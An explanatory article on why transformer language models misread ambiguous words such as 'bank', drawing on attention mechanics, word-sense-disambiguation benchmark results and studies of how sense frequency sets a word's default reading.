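# Why language models misread ambiguous words in context

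## Ambiguous words and how a transformer reads them

Language models sometimes answer a question as if an ambiguous word had a meaning that the rest of the text rules out. Suppose a model is given "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank" and is then asked "Can he make an ATM transaction?" Most people picture a riverbank and answer no, but a model may answer yes, as if John had walked to a financial bank. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) uses this prompt to introduce the term "contextualization errors" for failures to use the surrounding text when interpreting a word.

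They also include a real dialogue with Google's Gemini from September 2024. The user wrote that John was going fishing and had walked over to the bank, and asked whether there was water there. Gemini answered yes and explained that rivers and other bodies of water have banks. The user then wrote that John had noticed he had no cash, and asked whether he could make an ATM transaction "at this bank". Gemini again answered yes, saying that most banks have ATMs on their premises, even though it had explained the riverside meaning one message earlier. A single dialogue shows that the error happens but not how often, and the next section covers the rates.

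### Senses and cues

Linguists call each meaning of a word a sense. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives two dictionary senses for "bank": an institution that takes deposits and lends the money on, and sloping land, especially beside water. Speakers today would notice no connection between the two, so "bank" is a homonym. A polyseme is a word with related senses. "Mouse" is a polyseme because the computer device looks a little like the animal. So is "book", which, in an example from *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026), can mean an object that falls on someone's toe or a work that counts as its author's greatest.

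Jurafsky and Martin apply "polysemy" to every kind of ambiguity between senses, and Lepori and colleagues likewise call "bank" polysemous. The narrower usage, which covers only related senses, is more useful here, partly because "bank" is both homonymous and polysemous. Besides the institution and the riverside, Jurafsky and Martin list the building the institution occupies, which is the relevant sense in a question about an ATM. A model that confused the institution with its building would rarely say anything odd, but if it confused either with a riverside, it could say that John withdrew cash from a muddy slope.

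One test for separate senses is to use a word both ways in one sentence. "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds odd, and Jurafsky and Martin take this as evidence that "serve" has two senses there. "John fished from the bank and then borrowed money from it" also sounds odd. Polysemes often sound more natural in this test. For example, a school can stand on the site of a church and also receive a reprimand from inspectors, although the first describes a building and the second an institution.

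The words that show which sense applies are the cue. In the prompt about John, the cue is "fishing", and "so" also helps by making the walk part of the fishing trip. "ATM" is strongly associated with the other sense, but it isn't evidence of where John is, because the user is only asking whether an ATM transaction is possible there. A system that relied only on association would still count "ATM" as evidence for that sense.

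### From the word to a vector

Chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network, and mostly on the decoder-only kind, which processes a text and predicts what comes next. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words, and looks up each one in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers set during training. The original transformer of 2017 used 512 numbers per vector, and large models use up to tens of thousands. "Bank" gets the same vector in a story about fishing and in a mortgage contract. The model also needs each token's position in the text, and many designs add a second vector for it at the start, but position carries no information about the neighbouring words.

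A dictionary has two entries for "bank", but a transformer has one row for both senses. Grindrod shows that in BERT, an older Google transformer whose lookup step works the same way, the nearest neighbours of the starting vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". Grindrod also points out that the architecture makes no strong distinction between homonyms and polysemes, since in both cases it starts from one vector and modifies it to suit the context. The design doesn't require the model to pick a sense from a list at any step. When researchers call a word's sense settled, they can only mean that its vector has moved far enough towards one sense for the rest of the network to process it as having that sense, which is a matter of degree.

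### What the layers do

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to 96 or more in large ones. A token's vector after each layer is its hidden state at that depth. Every layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the existing vector without overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the hidden state as the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Anything in the sum stays there until a later layer removes it, so halfway up the stack the hidden state of "bank" still includes its ambiguous starting vector, along with anything the context has contributed.

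Attention heads make that contribution. Suppose "bank" is the token at position *i*. A head computes a query vector from the hidden state of "bank", and a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state of each token up to and including "bank". It compares the query with every key and uses the results to weight the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

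Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, *d*ₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the key of "fishing" matches the query of "bank" well, "fishing" gets a large weight and its value vector dominates the sum. The layer then resizes the result and adds it to the hidden state of "bank". Each layer has many heads that do this in parallel with their own learned parameters, so one may respond to grammar and another to topic.

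Elhage and colleagues also point out that one set of weights determines which tokens a head attends to and another determines what information it copies from them. A head at "bank" could put nearly all its attention on "fishing" and copy only the fact that the word ends in "-ing". When a model misreads "bank", heavy attention to "fishing" is therefore weak evidence that the head copied the information pointing to a riverside.

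The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) stress in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. So the feed-forward block cannot get information from "fishing" six or seven words back. But it can transform a vector that already mixes "bank" with something about fishing, perhaps into one closer to "riverside".

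The condition *j* ≤ *i* under the sum is the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In practice, the model sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, and the softmax turns these into weights of zero. "Bank" can draw on "fishing", which precedes it, but not on "ATM". If the sentence were "John walks over to the bank because he is going fishing", the hidden state of "bank" would contain no information from "fishing" at any layer, and the model would have to combine the two at a later token. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", in which "it" could still refer to the chicken (if the next words are "was too tired") or the road (if they are "was too wide"). They suggest that the vector for "it" may carry aspects of both.

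After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state of the last token, which in the bare prompt about John is the question mark. A final matrix converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model chooses its next token from these. What the layers have computed about John's bank therefore affects the answer only if attention has carried it to the last position, either directly or through tokens in between.

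### Why the order of the layers matters

A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, so it can't use a later layer's results for any token. When layer 10 processes the question mark, it can use the representation of "bank" from layer 9 but not the one from layer 20, even though "bank" comes earlier in the text. A person reading the prompt from left to right, by contrast, has usually finished processing "bank" before reaching the question.

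Suppose, for illustration, that the heads that carry information from "fishing" into "bank" are in layer 12. A head at the question mark that attends to "bank" in layer 13 or later retrieves the riverside sense. A head that does so in layer 8 retrieves something still close to the starting vector, with both senses in it. If most of this attention happens around layer 8, the update in layer 12 comes too late to help. Lepori and colleagues propose that many misreadings arise this way, and the later section on their race hypothesis examines the evidence. The model may still answer correctly when "bank" is updated too late, because the question mark can also attend to "fishing" directly.

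Generated text avoids this restriction because each token the model writes becomes new input that every layer can use. This makes the Gemini dialogue a less clear example than it seems. By the second question, the model's own sentence about rivers was available from the first layer on, so a delay in interpreting the first "bank" is unlikely to be the full explanation. The second question also contains another "bank", in "at this bank". This is a separate token, although Lepori and colleagues describe Gemini as interpreting the same instance of the word in two ways. It starts from the same table row as the first, but with "cash" and "ATM" close by and "fishing" a whole message away. The single prompt about John is a clearer example because it has only one "bank" and no reply in the middle.

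### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is an output that depends on a sense of a word that the context rules out. This excludes errors with other causes and outputs that depend on a sense the context allows, although both can look like misreadings if you see only the output.

Some texts don't rule out either sense of an ambiguous word. An angler may well stop at a savings bank first to get cash for bait, so a "yes" to the ATM question is strained but not absurd. The test items that Lepori and colleagues built are similarly loose. One of them reads "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", which could still describe a savings bank. The researchers wrote their cues by hand to bias a model towards one sense, which doesn't require excluding the other. When a text leaves both senses open, one can at most fault a model for not mentioning its assumption. The Gemini dialogue is a clearer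 case of misreading, because the exchange about water had already fixed the sense.

The words "depends on" exclude wrong answers that have other causes, such as missing knowledge. WordNet, a large database of English word senses, lists "mark" among the words for a gullible person, next to "chump" and "patsy". A model that never learned this sense cannot arrive at it, however clear the cue. A model can also read the word correctly and then make a bad inference. It might treat the bank as a riverside and still answer yes, inferring that popular fishing spots have cash machines. Conversely, a model can misread the word and still give the right answer. It could place John in a savings bank and answer no because he left his card at home, and a scorer would mark that as correct.

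A one-word answer is not enough to tell these cases apart. Gemini's stated reasons help, since "most banks have ATMs" is unlikely to be about riverbanks, but they are also model output, not a record of how the model reached its answer. Lepori and colleagues avoid most of this inference by asking about the sense directly. For each item they ask both "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?", and they count the item as correct only if the model gets both right, so a model that always says yes scores zero.

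### Where the computation can fail

A real misreading of John's bank can arise in several ways. The default sense of "bank", the one the model uses when the context gives little help, may be so strongly financial that a single mention of fishing cannot outweigh it. The attention heads at "bank" may give "fishing" too little weight or copy the wrong information from it. The riverside sense may also reach "bank" too late, in layers above those where the model uses it to process the question. Even if the correct sense reaches the last position in time, the layers above may still raise the score of "Yes" because "bank" and "ATM" occur together so often in the training text.

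## How often current models choose the wrong sense

The best models of 2026 choose the wrong dictionary sense for a word about 4% of the time when researchers test them directly. The figure falls to about 1% if the only errors counted are confusions between clearly different senses, such as "bank" meaning a riverside and "bank" meaning a financial institution. However, the test gives models a good deal of help that a prompt like the one about John doesn't provide.

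Researchers test this with a task called word sense disambiguation. They mark one word in a sentence, list its dictionary senses, usually from WordNet, and tell the model to choose one. An answer counts as correct if it matches the sense that human annotators chose. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The model has to decide whether "building" means a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction trade, or the people inside.

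### The lexEN benchmark

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current figures, from tests of 57 models. Its dataset, lexEN, contains 4,861 marked words with correct answers, and its testing software and public leaderboard are called SenseBench. The main prompt gives the model the sentence, with up to five sentences before it and one after. It also lists every WordNet sense of the word, with a definition, some synonyms and some examples for each. The model replies with the number of the sense it chooses.

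The researchers built lexEN by correcting an older benchmark of 4,917 items. Another team had already corrected that benchmark in 2022. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the researchers flagged the 363 on which at least six variants disagreed with the official answer. Three professional lexicographers then judged the flagged items independently, without knowing the official answer or which sense any model preferred. When two of the three agreed on a sense, it became the new answer. This changed 211 answers, and the researchers dropped 56 items because the lexicographers either all disagreed or found the item unanswerable.

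One of the old official answers was wrong. For the sentence "American companies walked away with stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields", it gave the sense of "field" as a piece of cleared, enclosed land. All three lexicographers and the three leading models chose the sense that covers oil fields.

The table gives the percentage of items each model answered correctly. Within each row, the same answers are scored against different answer keys.

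| Model | Original key | 2022 key | lexEN | lexEN, broad senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 76.6 |

The top three models, which the researchers ran in June and July 2026, are too close to rank. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 93.4%. The small Phi 4 Mini came last in the published ranking with 64.0%, barely better than always choosing the most frequent sense.

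WordNet lists the most frequent sense first, so a model could get many items right just by favouring the top of the list. To test this, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses and retested five strong models. Accuracy fell by only 0.23 percentage points on average, even though the share of items for which the first listed sense was correct fell from 62% to 25%. Position matters more for weak models. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled their lists, the score of the small Llama 3.2 1B fell from 56 to 40.

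### What the list of senses gives away

A model that sees the list of definitions only has to recognise which one fits best. It doesn't have to notice that the word is ambiguous or already know its senses. For example, a model that had never learned that a "mark" can be a gullible person could still pick that sense from the list. Philippov and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound on how well the same models would do if they had to produce the sense unaided.

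The scores may also be too low, because some of the remaining errors are probably in the answer key. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored ten points higher under lexEN than under the original key. This gain calls for some caution because the lexicographers only saw items that GPT-5.5 had disputed, so a correction could only move the key towards a reading that at least one GPT-5.5 variant preferred. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were selected, gained almost as much as GPT-5.5 from the last round of corrections (3.3 points against 3.8). Lexicographers have not yet checked a random sample of the other 4,554 items.

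All three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the disputed items. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.537. In one case they had to decide whether a quoted scientist had said something aloud or merely expressed it in words, which they couldn't tell from the text. The leading models chose the correct sense for only 65% to 68% of the 307 disputed items that stayed in lexEN. I calculate from these percentages that those items make up 6% of the benchmark but account for about half of GPT-5.5's errors.

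### Broad senses

Confusing a riverside with a savings bank is a much larger error than confusing saying with saying aloud. To measure the larger errors, Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts and regraded the same answers. The three leading models then scored 98.6% or 98.7%. Their scores on the disputed items rose to about 87%, and the lexicographers' agreement (kappa) rose to 0.740.

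Merging senses can only raise a score, so the researchers also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. On the disputed items, random merging raised scores about half as much as the real grouping, which suggests that the real grouping removes distinctions that people and models confuse. The real grouping comes from Glite, the language-learning company where most of the researchers work. Under three public groupings, the leading models averaged 78% to 81% on the disputed items, so the 98.7% score on the full set may also be somewhat high.

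For a homonym like "bank", however, 98.7% may understate accuracy, because Glite's grouping still separates many related senses. In a sample of 100 words, it had 2.86 groups per word, against 2.34 for a grouping that separates only unrelated senses. The 1.3% error rate therefore probably includes some confusions between related senses.

### Comparison with a human expert

A year earlier, models were clearly behind people. Meconi and colleagues gave an expert annotator 400 random items from the benchmark that lexEN later corrected. Philippov and colleagues report that the expert scored 91.25 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. GPT-5.5 scored 91.8 on the 2022 key, about the same as the expert, although the prompts differed and the expert answered only a sample of the items. Mistakes in the key probably lowered the expert's score as well.

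Many of GPT-4o's errors were also less serious than the gap suggests. In a sentence about five men and women ringing church bells, it took "men" to mean human beings in general. In another, a stranger lost in thought "started to cross the street" just as a van roared through the intersection, and GPT-4o chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in alarm. Only the second error is the kind of misreading that matters in the example of John's bank. The van may have contributed to it, just as "ATM" could pull a model towards the financial sense of "bank", but we can't tell from the answer alone.

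### Tests without a list

In the Word-in-Context test, the model sees two sentences containing the same word and judges whether the word has the same meaning in both. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six open models, all much older or smaller than the leaders on lexEN, with and without a list of the word's senses. With broad senses and no request for an explanation, average accuracy was 74.9% without the list and 81.0% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

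Their results for "bank" show how much the form of the question can matter. When given one sentence and a list of the two senses, Llama 3 8B chose correctly between the financial institution and the riverside 97% of the time. When it had to compare two sentences without a list, it got 54% of 46 pairs right. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 99% and 91% on the same two tasks. The small model could evidently tell the two senses apart, but it did not reliably do so when comparing sentences.

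This doesn't mean that it misread "bank" in nearly half the pairs. Across all words, the models were much more likely to report a false difference than to miss a real one. Without a list or an explanation, they correctly classified 94% of the pairs with different meanings but only 56% of those with the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues also had people examine 120 errors from the broad-sense test. In 54 cases the model had misidentified a meaning, and in 21 it had identified both meanings correctly but given the wrong final answer. In another 39, the annotators agreed with the model rather than the official label.

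In word sense induction, the model has even less guidance because it must sort sentences containing the same word by meaning without being told how many groups to form. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, used a score that rewards groups for containing only one meaning and for including every sentence with that meaning. GPT-4o scored 66.9 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.2, both below the 73.6 scored by putting every sentence into one group.

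That baseline is hard to beat because most words in ordinary text are used mainly in one sense, so every unnecessary split lowers the score. The task also tests more than word meaning, since the Llama models tended to stop following the instructions after about 300 sentences and some replies were hard to convert into groups. The low scores are good evidence that these models were poor at building a sense inventory, but they don't strongly suggest that the models misunderstood individual sentences.

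Models do much better when they can explain a word's meaning in their own words. Meconi and colleagues had people grade free explanations by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and accuracy reached 98%. Much of the improvement probably comes from not having to match WordNet's finest distinctions. Whether removing the list of senses lowers a model's score therefore depends on whether the model still has to reproduce someone else's boundaries between senses.

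### Rare senses and translation

Averages over ordinary text can hide errors on rare senses, because a model gets many items right just by choosing the most common sense. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that even very large models still do worse on uncommon senses. One of the test sets behind this conclusion, 42D, contains 370 items from 42 subject areas, and the correct answer is never the first sense in WordNet. GPT-4o scored 76.8 on it, compared with 82.3 on the main benchmark. On 476 items that all the specialised systems had got wrong, it scored 45.6, though some of the reference answers may be wrong.

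The lexEN figures limit how bad this problem can be for newer models. The most frequent sense is wrong for 38.4% of the items. Even if all of GPT-5.5's errors fell on those items, it would still have got about 88% of them right, or about 94% with broad senses. But many of these items involve senses that are only slightly less common than the most frequent one, so accuracy on rare senses could be lower.

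Translation can reveal when a model has chosen the wrong sense of a word. To translate "bank" into German, for example, a model must choose between "Bank", the financial institution, and "Ufer", the side of a river. The DiBiMT benchmark tests systems on English sentences that each contain an ambiguous word, using human-checked lists of good and bad translations in languages including Chinese, German, Italian, Russian and Slovene. According to Navigli, GPT-4 translated the ambiguous word suitably in about 70% of cases on average, and in around 60% for some languages.

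These results are much worse than the lexEN scores, but the two aren't directly comparable. DiBiMT concentrates on the less common senses that systems tend to get wrong, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. A model may also understand the English word but not know the right Slovene word. Still, translation is closer to everyday use than a multiple-choice test, because the model has to choose a meaning while doing another task.

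### A word met in passing

*Inspicio* (Ciletti, 2026), a study of Latin and Ancient Greek, lists three assumptions behind standard tests: a dictionary of senses exists, the ambiguous word is marked or easy to identify, and the candidate senses are available. The prompt about John marks no word and lists no senses. The user asks about an ATM, and the model has to work out that the answer depends on the meaning of "bank".

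Given these high scores, a leading model that places John in a financial bank can almost certainly recognise the riverside sense when a nearby cue supports it. The misreading more likely comes from how the model applied that ability to the particular prompt.

The scores are much weaker evidence about what the model computes at the ambiguous word itself. The SenseBench prompt puts the definitions after the passage, so the model can attend directly to both the cue and the ambiguous word as it processes them. It could therefore choose correctly even if the hidden state of "bank" were still close to its starting point. The model can also attend directly to the cue when it answers a question about an ATM, but that question doesn't prompt it to compare two senses of "bank".

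The scores also don't cover long prompts. The SenseBench passages have at most seven sentences, whereas a user may paste in a contract or an email thread where the cue is several pages from the ambiguous word. Even if accuracy stayed the same, a document with 1,000 ambiguous words would produce about 13 errors at the 1.3% rate for broad senses. Most would go unnoticed because no question would depend on those words.

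## The default sense a word starts with

The word "bank" has the same starting vector whether it means a savings bank or a riverbank. Training adjusts that vector slightly for each passage that contains the word. If nine in ten of those passages are about finance, most of the adjustments will suit the financial sense, and the vector will probably lean toward it. The clearest mathematical account of this lean concerns an older, simpler kind of word vector.

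### A weighted sum of senses

Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the early 2010s, give each word a single vector that never changes with context. They derive it from the words that tend to appear nearby. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed that under a simple model of text, such a vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors for the word's senses. For a word with two senses:

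$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{finance}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{river}}$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the number of times each sense occurs in the training text. If 90% of uses are financial, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The two sense vectors are hypothetical. To get them, someone would have to replace every "bank" in the text with "bank1" or "bank2", then train vectors for the new words while keeping all the others fixed.

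The proof assumes that each short stretch of text has a hidden topic, represented by a vector *c* drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The topic generates the words in that stretch independently, each with a probability proportional to exp(*c* · *v*), where *v* is the word's vector. The proof also assumes that the sum that turns these values into probabilities depends almost entirely on the length of *c*, not its direction. Under these assumptions, a word's vector is approximately the average of the vectors around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for every word. So if 90% of the passages containing "bank" are about finance, those passages get 90% of the weight in the average.

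The model's prediction is fairly accurate, even though the model ignores grammar and word order and so is clearly false as a description of language. Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the vectors and compared the new vectors with the predicted weighted sums. With 1,000 merged pairs, the average cosine similarity for GloVe was 0.91, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. It was still 0.77 when they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

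For real ambiguous words, the word vectors lay fairly close to some combination of sense vectors built from WordNet's definitions and examples, with average cosines of 0.72 to 0.76. This second test doesn't measure whether the weights in that combination match the frequencies of the senses.

### Recovering the senses

The formula alone doesn't reveal a word's senses, because one vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrowed the options by making all words share a limited set of directions, a technique called sparse coding:

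$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j}\, A_j + \eta_w, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ nonzero}$$

The *A*ⱼ are the shared directions, the coefficients α give the amount of each in the word *w*, and η is the remaining error. An algorithm chooses the directions and coefficients together to minimize the squared errors. About 2,000 directions worked best, with at most five per word. The direction for clothing has to help reconstruct the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie", so it can't be an arbitrary piece of one vector.

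For "tie", the method found five directions. Four had nearest words that included "trousers" and "blouse"; "league" and "teams"; "goalless" and "scoreline"; and "wires" and "cables". The fifth, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake. For "spring", the method found separate directions for car suspensions, flowers and creeks.

Rare senses are harder to recover. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added directions with small coefficients, which were hard to tell from noise. A sense that accounts for 1% of a word's uses may therefore be present in the vector but too weak for this method to find.

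### From static vectors to transformers

The theorem doesn't cover a transformer's lookup table. Training adjusts the table together with all the layers above it, and a row only has to be usable by those layers. In principle, the row for "bank" could be little more than an identifier, and the feed-forward blocks could store both senses and the preference for one of them.

There are still reasons to expect some resemblance. A transformer's last step also gives each word a probability proportional to exp(*c* · *v*), where *c* is the final hidden state and *v* is the word's vector. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, uses the same table of vectors for this step and the initial lookup. The mixed neighbours of "rock" in BERT are also consistent with a resemblance. But this evidence doesn't show that the weights match the frequencies of the senses. So the default sense in a transformer is best understood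 as a tendency of the whole network when context gives little help, and the starting vector may account for only part of it.

### The default as odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a default can outweigh a relevant cue. Suppose the odds for "bank" start at 9 to 1 in favour of finance, and that "fishing" is five times as likely to appear near a riverbank as near a financial one. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the cue:

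$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{9}{5}$$

Finance is still more likely, at 9/14, or 64%. A second, independent cue of the same strength changes the odds to 9 to 25, which makes the river more likely, at about 74%. A single cue would have to favour the river by more than 9 to 1 to make it the more likely sense. Arora and colleagues use the same rule to identify a word's sense in a passage. They take the starting probabilities from the word's coefficients and adjust them for how well the passage fits each direction.

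A transformer may depart from this calculation. A weight of 0.1 in a vector is not a probability of 10%, because later layers can amplify a weak component or suppress a strong one. Cues are also rarely independent. "Fishing" and "rod" often occur together, so the second adds less evidence than it would alone. Finally, the calculation assumes that the model uses every cue at full strength, but an attention head may give "fishing" little weight.

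Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found an apparently strong interaction between cues. They told Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. An ordinary sentence about a mouse had almost no effect by itself, but placed after the instruction, it made the model prefer "mouse" again.

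This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the effect of a cue depends on what else is in the prompt. The researchers measured probabilities, and when "letter" starts near 0%, even a large change in its odds barely changes its probability. The sentence could have changed the odds by the same factor both times.

### Evidence that frequency sets the default

Başar, Matusevych and colleagues tested seven models on "may" and "must" in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026). Both words can express likelihood, but "may" can also express permission and "must" can also express obligation. "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex has to be there or that Alex is probably there. In mostly written American English, "may" expresses likelihood in 83% of uses, while "must" expresses obligation or a similar sense in 84%.

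For their first measure, the researchers took sentences in which each word's sense was known and averaged the word's hidden states separately for each sense to get a typical vector. They then classified the word in a new sentence by which typical vector was closer to its hidden state. The table gives the percentage of single sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles that this method classified correctly.

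| | "may", permission | "may", likelihood | "must", obligation | "must", likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uses in general text | 17 | 83 | 84 | 16 |
| GPT-2 | 26 | 99 | 99 | 8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 99 | 98 | 19 |
| RoBERTa | 95 | 99 | 95 | 87 |

GPT-2 and Pythia strongly favour the common meaning of each word. Both have a causal mask, so in "there must be a lower back injury as well", the hidden state of "must" depends only on "there" and "must". RoBERTa can also use the words that follow, and it does well on both meanings. In other sentences with helpful context before the word, GPT-2 scored 95% to 97% and Pythia 90% to 100%. The preference for the common meaning therefore shows up mainly when the model has little context to use.

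The lowest scores probably exaggerate the bias. GPT-2 scored 8% on the "likelihood" sense of "must", which means that 92% of those uses were closer to the other sense's average than to their own. A few unusually large vectors could distort an average enough to produce this result.

The second measure was surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives a word in its context. In the three larger models, "may" had lower surprisal in contexts about likelihood and "must" had lower surprisal in contexts about obligation, which again matches the words' common senses. But the difference largely disappeared when the researchers removed introductory clauses such as "the wizard worries that". Much of the difference may therefore reflect how well verbs like "worries" predict "may", rather than a default sense stored with "may" itself.

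The study also included four small models with 13 to 15 million parameters. Two of them were trained only on speech addressed to children, where the researchers expected the proportions to be reversed. In a British sample of such speech, "may" is about permission in 56% of uses and "must" is about likelihood in 65%. The two models' preferences did not reverse. One of them scored 93% on "may" for likelihood and 51% on "may" for permission, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Models this small may have learned too little about either word. Still, this was the study's only comparison between training texts with different sense frequencies, and it didn't support the frequency explanation.

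Başar and colleagues had to take their frequencies from existing studies of other texts, because nobody has labelled the senses of "may" in the models' training data. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this problem by creating ambiguous words themselves. They merged pairs of unrelated words in a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories. In the recipes, for example, "marmalade" and "structure" both became "structalade". They made 48 altered versions of the two collections, with 1 to 50 artificial words, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on these and on the originals.

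One study tested the default sense of "structalade", an artificial homonym combining "structure" and "marmalade", by putting it in neutral sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other one" and comparing the model's hidden states with those for the same sentences containing either original word. The hidden states for artificial homonyms tended to be closer to those for whichever original word was more frequent. "Marmalade" occurs 6,673 times in the recipes and "structure" 334 times, so the "marmalade" sense of "structalade" is about 20 times as frequent as the "structure" sense.

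This is more direct evidence than the modal-verb study, because the researchers knew how often each sense occurred in the training text. However, they varied how many words were ambiguous but not the ratio between one word's senses. A stronger test would be to train one model with a 20 to 1 ratio for "structalade" and another with 1 to 20, and check whether the default sense reversed.

Regneri and colleagues also found no change in the lookup table as they added artificial homonyms, either in the spread of the vectors or in a measure of the table's overall complexity. In the recipe models, the changes were in the feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle layers. Much of the default could therefore come from the layers above the table, although these measures describe whole sets of weights and could miss a lean toward one sense in individual rows.

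Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, may also influence the default sense, alongside frequency in the original training text. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models became strongly biased towards one interpretation of ambiguous sentences after this tuning. Those ambiguities come from sentence structure, so the result may not apply to single words.

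### How much a strong default matters

If a default works like starting odds, a stronger one should be harder to override. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested this with temporary definitions. In one prompt, Wang defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor", then compared the probabilities the model gave to "forest" and to "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. In a control prompt, Wang gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class".

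In all 11 open models, the familiar meaning reduced the odds of the newly defined answer, on average by a factor of roughly 4 to 15 depending on the model. The models often still preferred the newly defined answer. In the "doctor" example, one small Gemma model favoured "forest" over "hospital" by about 3,000 to 1.

Interference was slightly greater when the model ordinarily had a stronger preference for the familiar answer. A preference ten times as strong reduced the odds of the new answer by a further factor of about 1.3. If the definition simply multiplied the starting odds, much more of that tenfold difference should remain. For antonyms, as when a prompt defines "small" as "big", there was no clear relationship. An explicit definition seems to displace most of the default, but an indirect cue like "fishing" may not.

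### Errors away from the common sense

Frequency doesn't explain every misreading, because models sometimes choose a rare sense over a common one. GPT-4o, for example, misread "start" as jumping in alarm, a much rarer sense than beginning. In the modal-verb study, GPT-2 correctly classified only 27% of the uses of "may" that expressed likelihood in speech to children, although this is the common sense in general text. That test had just 16 sentences for each sense, and the score rose to 57% when the researchers added the preceding conversation.

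In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings in their prompts, so that the word for "programmer" meant "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences into English. The models used the new meaning in 75% of responses and the familiar one in 19%. Even when the sentence suited the familiar meaning, they used the new one 64% of the time.

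Users who supply a definition usually want the model to use it, so most of these responses aren't errors. But when one version of the prompt told the models to rely on their knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any new rule, they still used the new meaning in 60% of responses. GPT-5.5 did so in 29% of responses with reasoning off and in none with it on. Two Qwen models became more likely to use the new meaning with reasoning on, even when told to ignore it. In these errors, text the models had just processed led them away from the word's default sense.

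Frequency had the expected effect in this study, but the effect was modest. The models adopted the new meaning for 71% of the most frequent words and 79% of the least frequent, a gap of 8 percentage points. Changing the sentence to suit the new meaning raised the rate by 22 points. The researchers chose words with little ambiguity, and the frequencies are for whole words, so they measure how familiar a word is rather than how common one sense is relative to another.

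A definition also influences a model much more than an example of unusual usage does. When Goworek and Dubossarsky showed Qwen2.5-14B a sentence with "letter" in place of "mouse", but no instruction, the model hardly ever used "letter" that way. In Wu and colleagues' study, giving the definition five times in a row was no more effective than giving it once (72% against 75%). Adding a second copy after the sentence raised the rate to 84%, so position mattered more than the number of copies.

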